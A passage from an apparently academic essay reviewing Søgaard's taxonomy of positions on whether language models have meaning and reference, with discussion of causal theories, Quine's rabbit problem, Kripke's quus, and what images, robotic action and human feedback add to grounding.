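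But functions can also be indeterminate. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, and in its natural surroundings these are mostly flies. Its visual system may have evolved to detect flies, food, or small dark moving things. Detecting any of these would have helped the frog's ancestors survive equally well, so their history alone doesn't clearly favour one description.

### Where the positions part

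Søgaard sorts the main views about models into five positions by the kind of meaning they allow and by what is supposed to provide reference.

| What models have | Defended by | Søgaard's main objection or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| No meaning at all | Searle, Bender and Koller | Models are too small to memorise their text, so they must learn how concepts relate |
| Relations between words, but no reference | Piantadosi and Hill | Text models line up with models of images and other languages |
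| Reference through a match in structure | Søgaard, in earlier work | Outside causes may matter too, for example for names |
| Reference through the speech community | Mandelkern and Linzen | It would also cover a model that had learned almost nothing |
| Reference only after human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière | Two identical models could differ in whether they refer |

He prefers a combination in which structure fixes some concepts, such as colours, and links to other speakers fix others, such as proper names. He also distinguishes reference to the world itself from a weaker kind, reference to some representation of the world. The evidence from matching structures supports only the weaker kind, so Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection about images could also be raised against it.

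In the objection about identical models, engineers give a model human feedback, but it already does so well that its weights don't change. The original and the "trained" copy are identical, yet only the copy would refer to anything. Søgaard finds this absurd, and it is odd. But a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from, and people who accept Twin Earth already accept that identical speakers can differ in what their words refer to.

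Søgaard also argues that external factors can't fully explain how a model turns out, because its random starting weights affect the result and neither the world nor the speech community determines them. This is not a very convincing argument against the causal theory of reference. Two people with different brains can both refer to Peano, and so might two models with different starting weights. Søgaard notes that such models often learn similar structures, so a defender of the causal theory can answer that the differences don't matter to reference.

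### What images, action and feedback add

Images connect a model to the world in a second way, besides text. A photograph of a cat depends on a cat having been in front of a camera, whatever anyone calls it. Captions therefore make it much harder to interpret "cat" as referring to cherries, provided that causes help determine what a word refers to. Rane and colleagues call training on images a first step towards human-like grounding. But images don't remove Quine's problem, because every photograph of a rabbit is also a photograph of undetached rabbit parts.

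Action rules out more interpretations than text alone. If someone asks a robot for a coconut and it brings a shoe, something has gone wrong, however we reinterpret the word "bring". But fetching can't show whether "rabbit" refers to a rabbit or to its parts, because a robot that brings the rabbit also brings the parts. It also doesn't help with words like "justice", since justice can't be fetched. People are in the same position, since they also learn from a limited number of encounters with rabbits. If people's words nevertheless have definite referents, something besides the evidence must settle them, such as history, naturalness or function.

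Human feedback adds correction to a model's training. Kripke's Wittgenstein concluded that we count someone as meaning addition if her answers agree with her community's, and that the community corrects her when they don't. A rater who marks 5 as the wrong answer to 68 + 57 gives a model something like this correction. This rules out quus, but not a variant that departs from addition only at numbers larger than any the raters have checked. Feedback also can't separate what is true from what the raters believe when the raters are right. A model then gets the same rewards whether its internal states track rivers or the raters' opinions about rivers.
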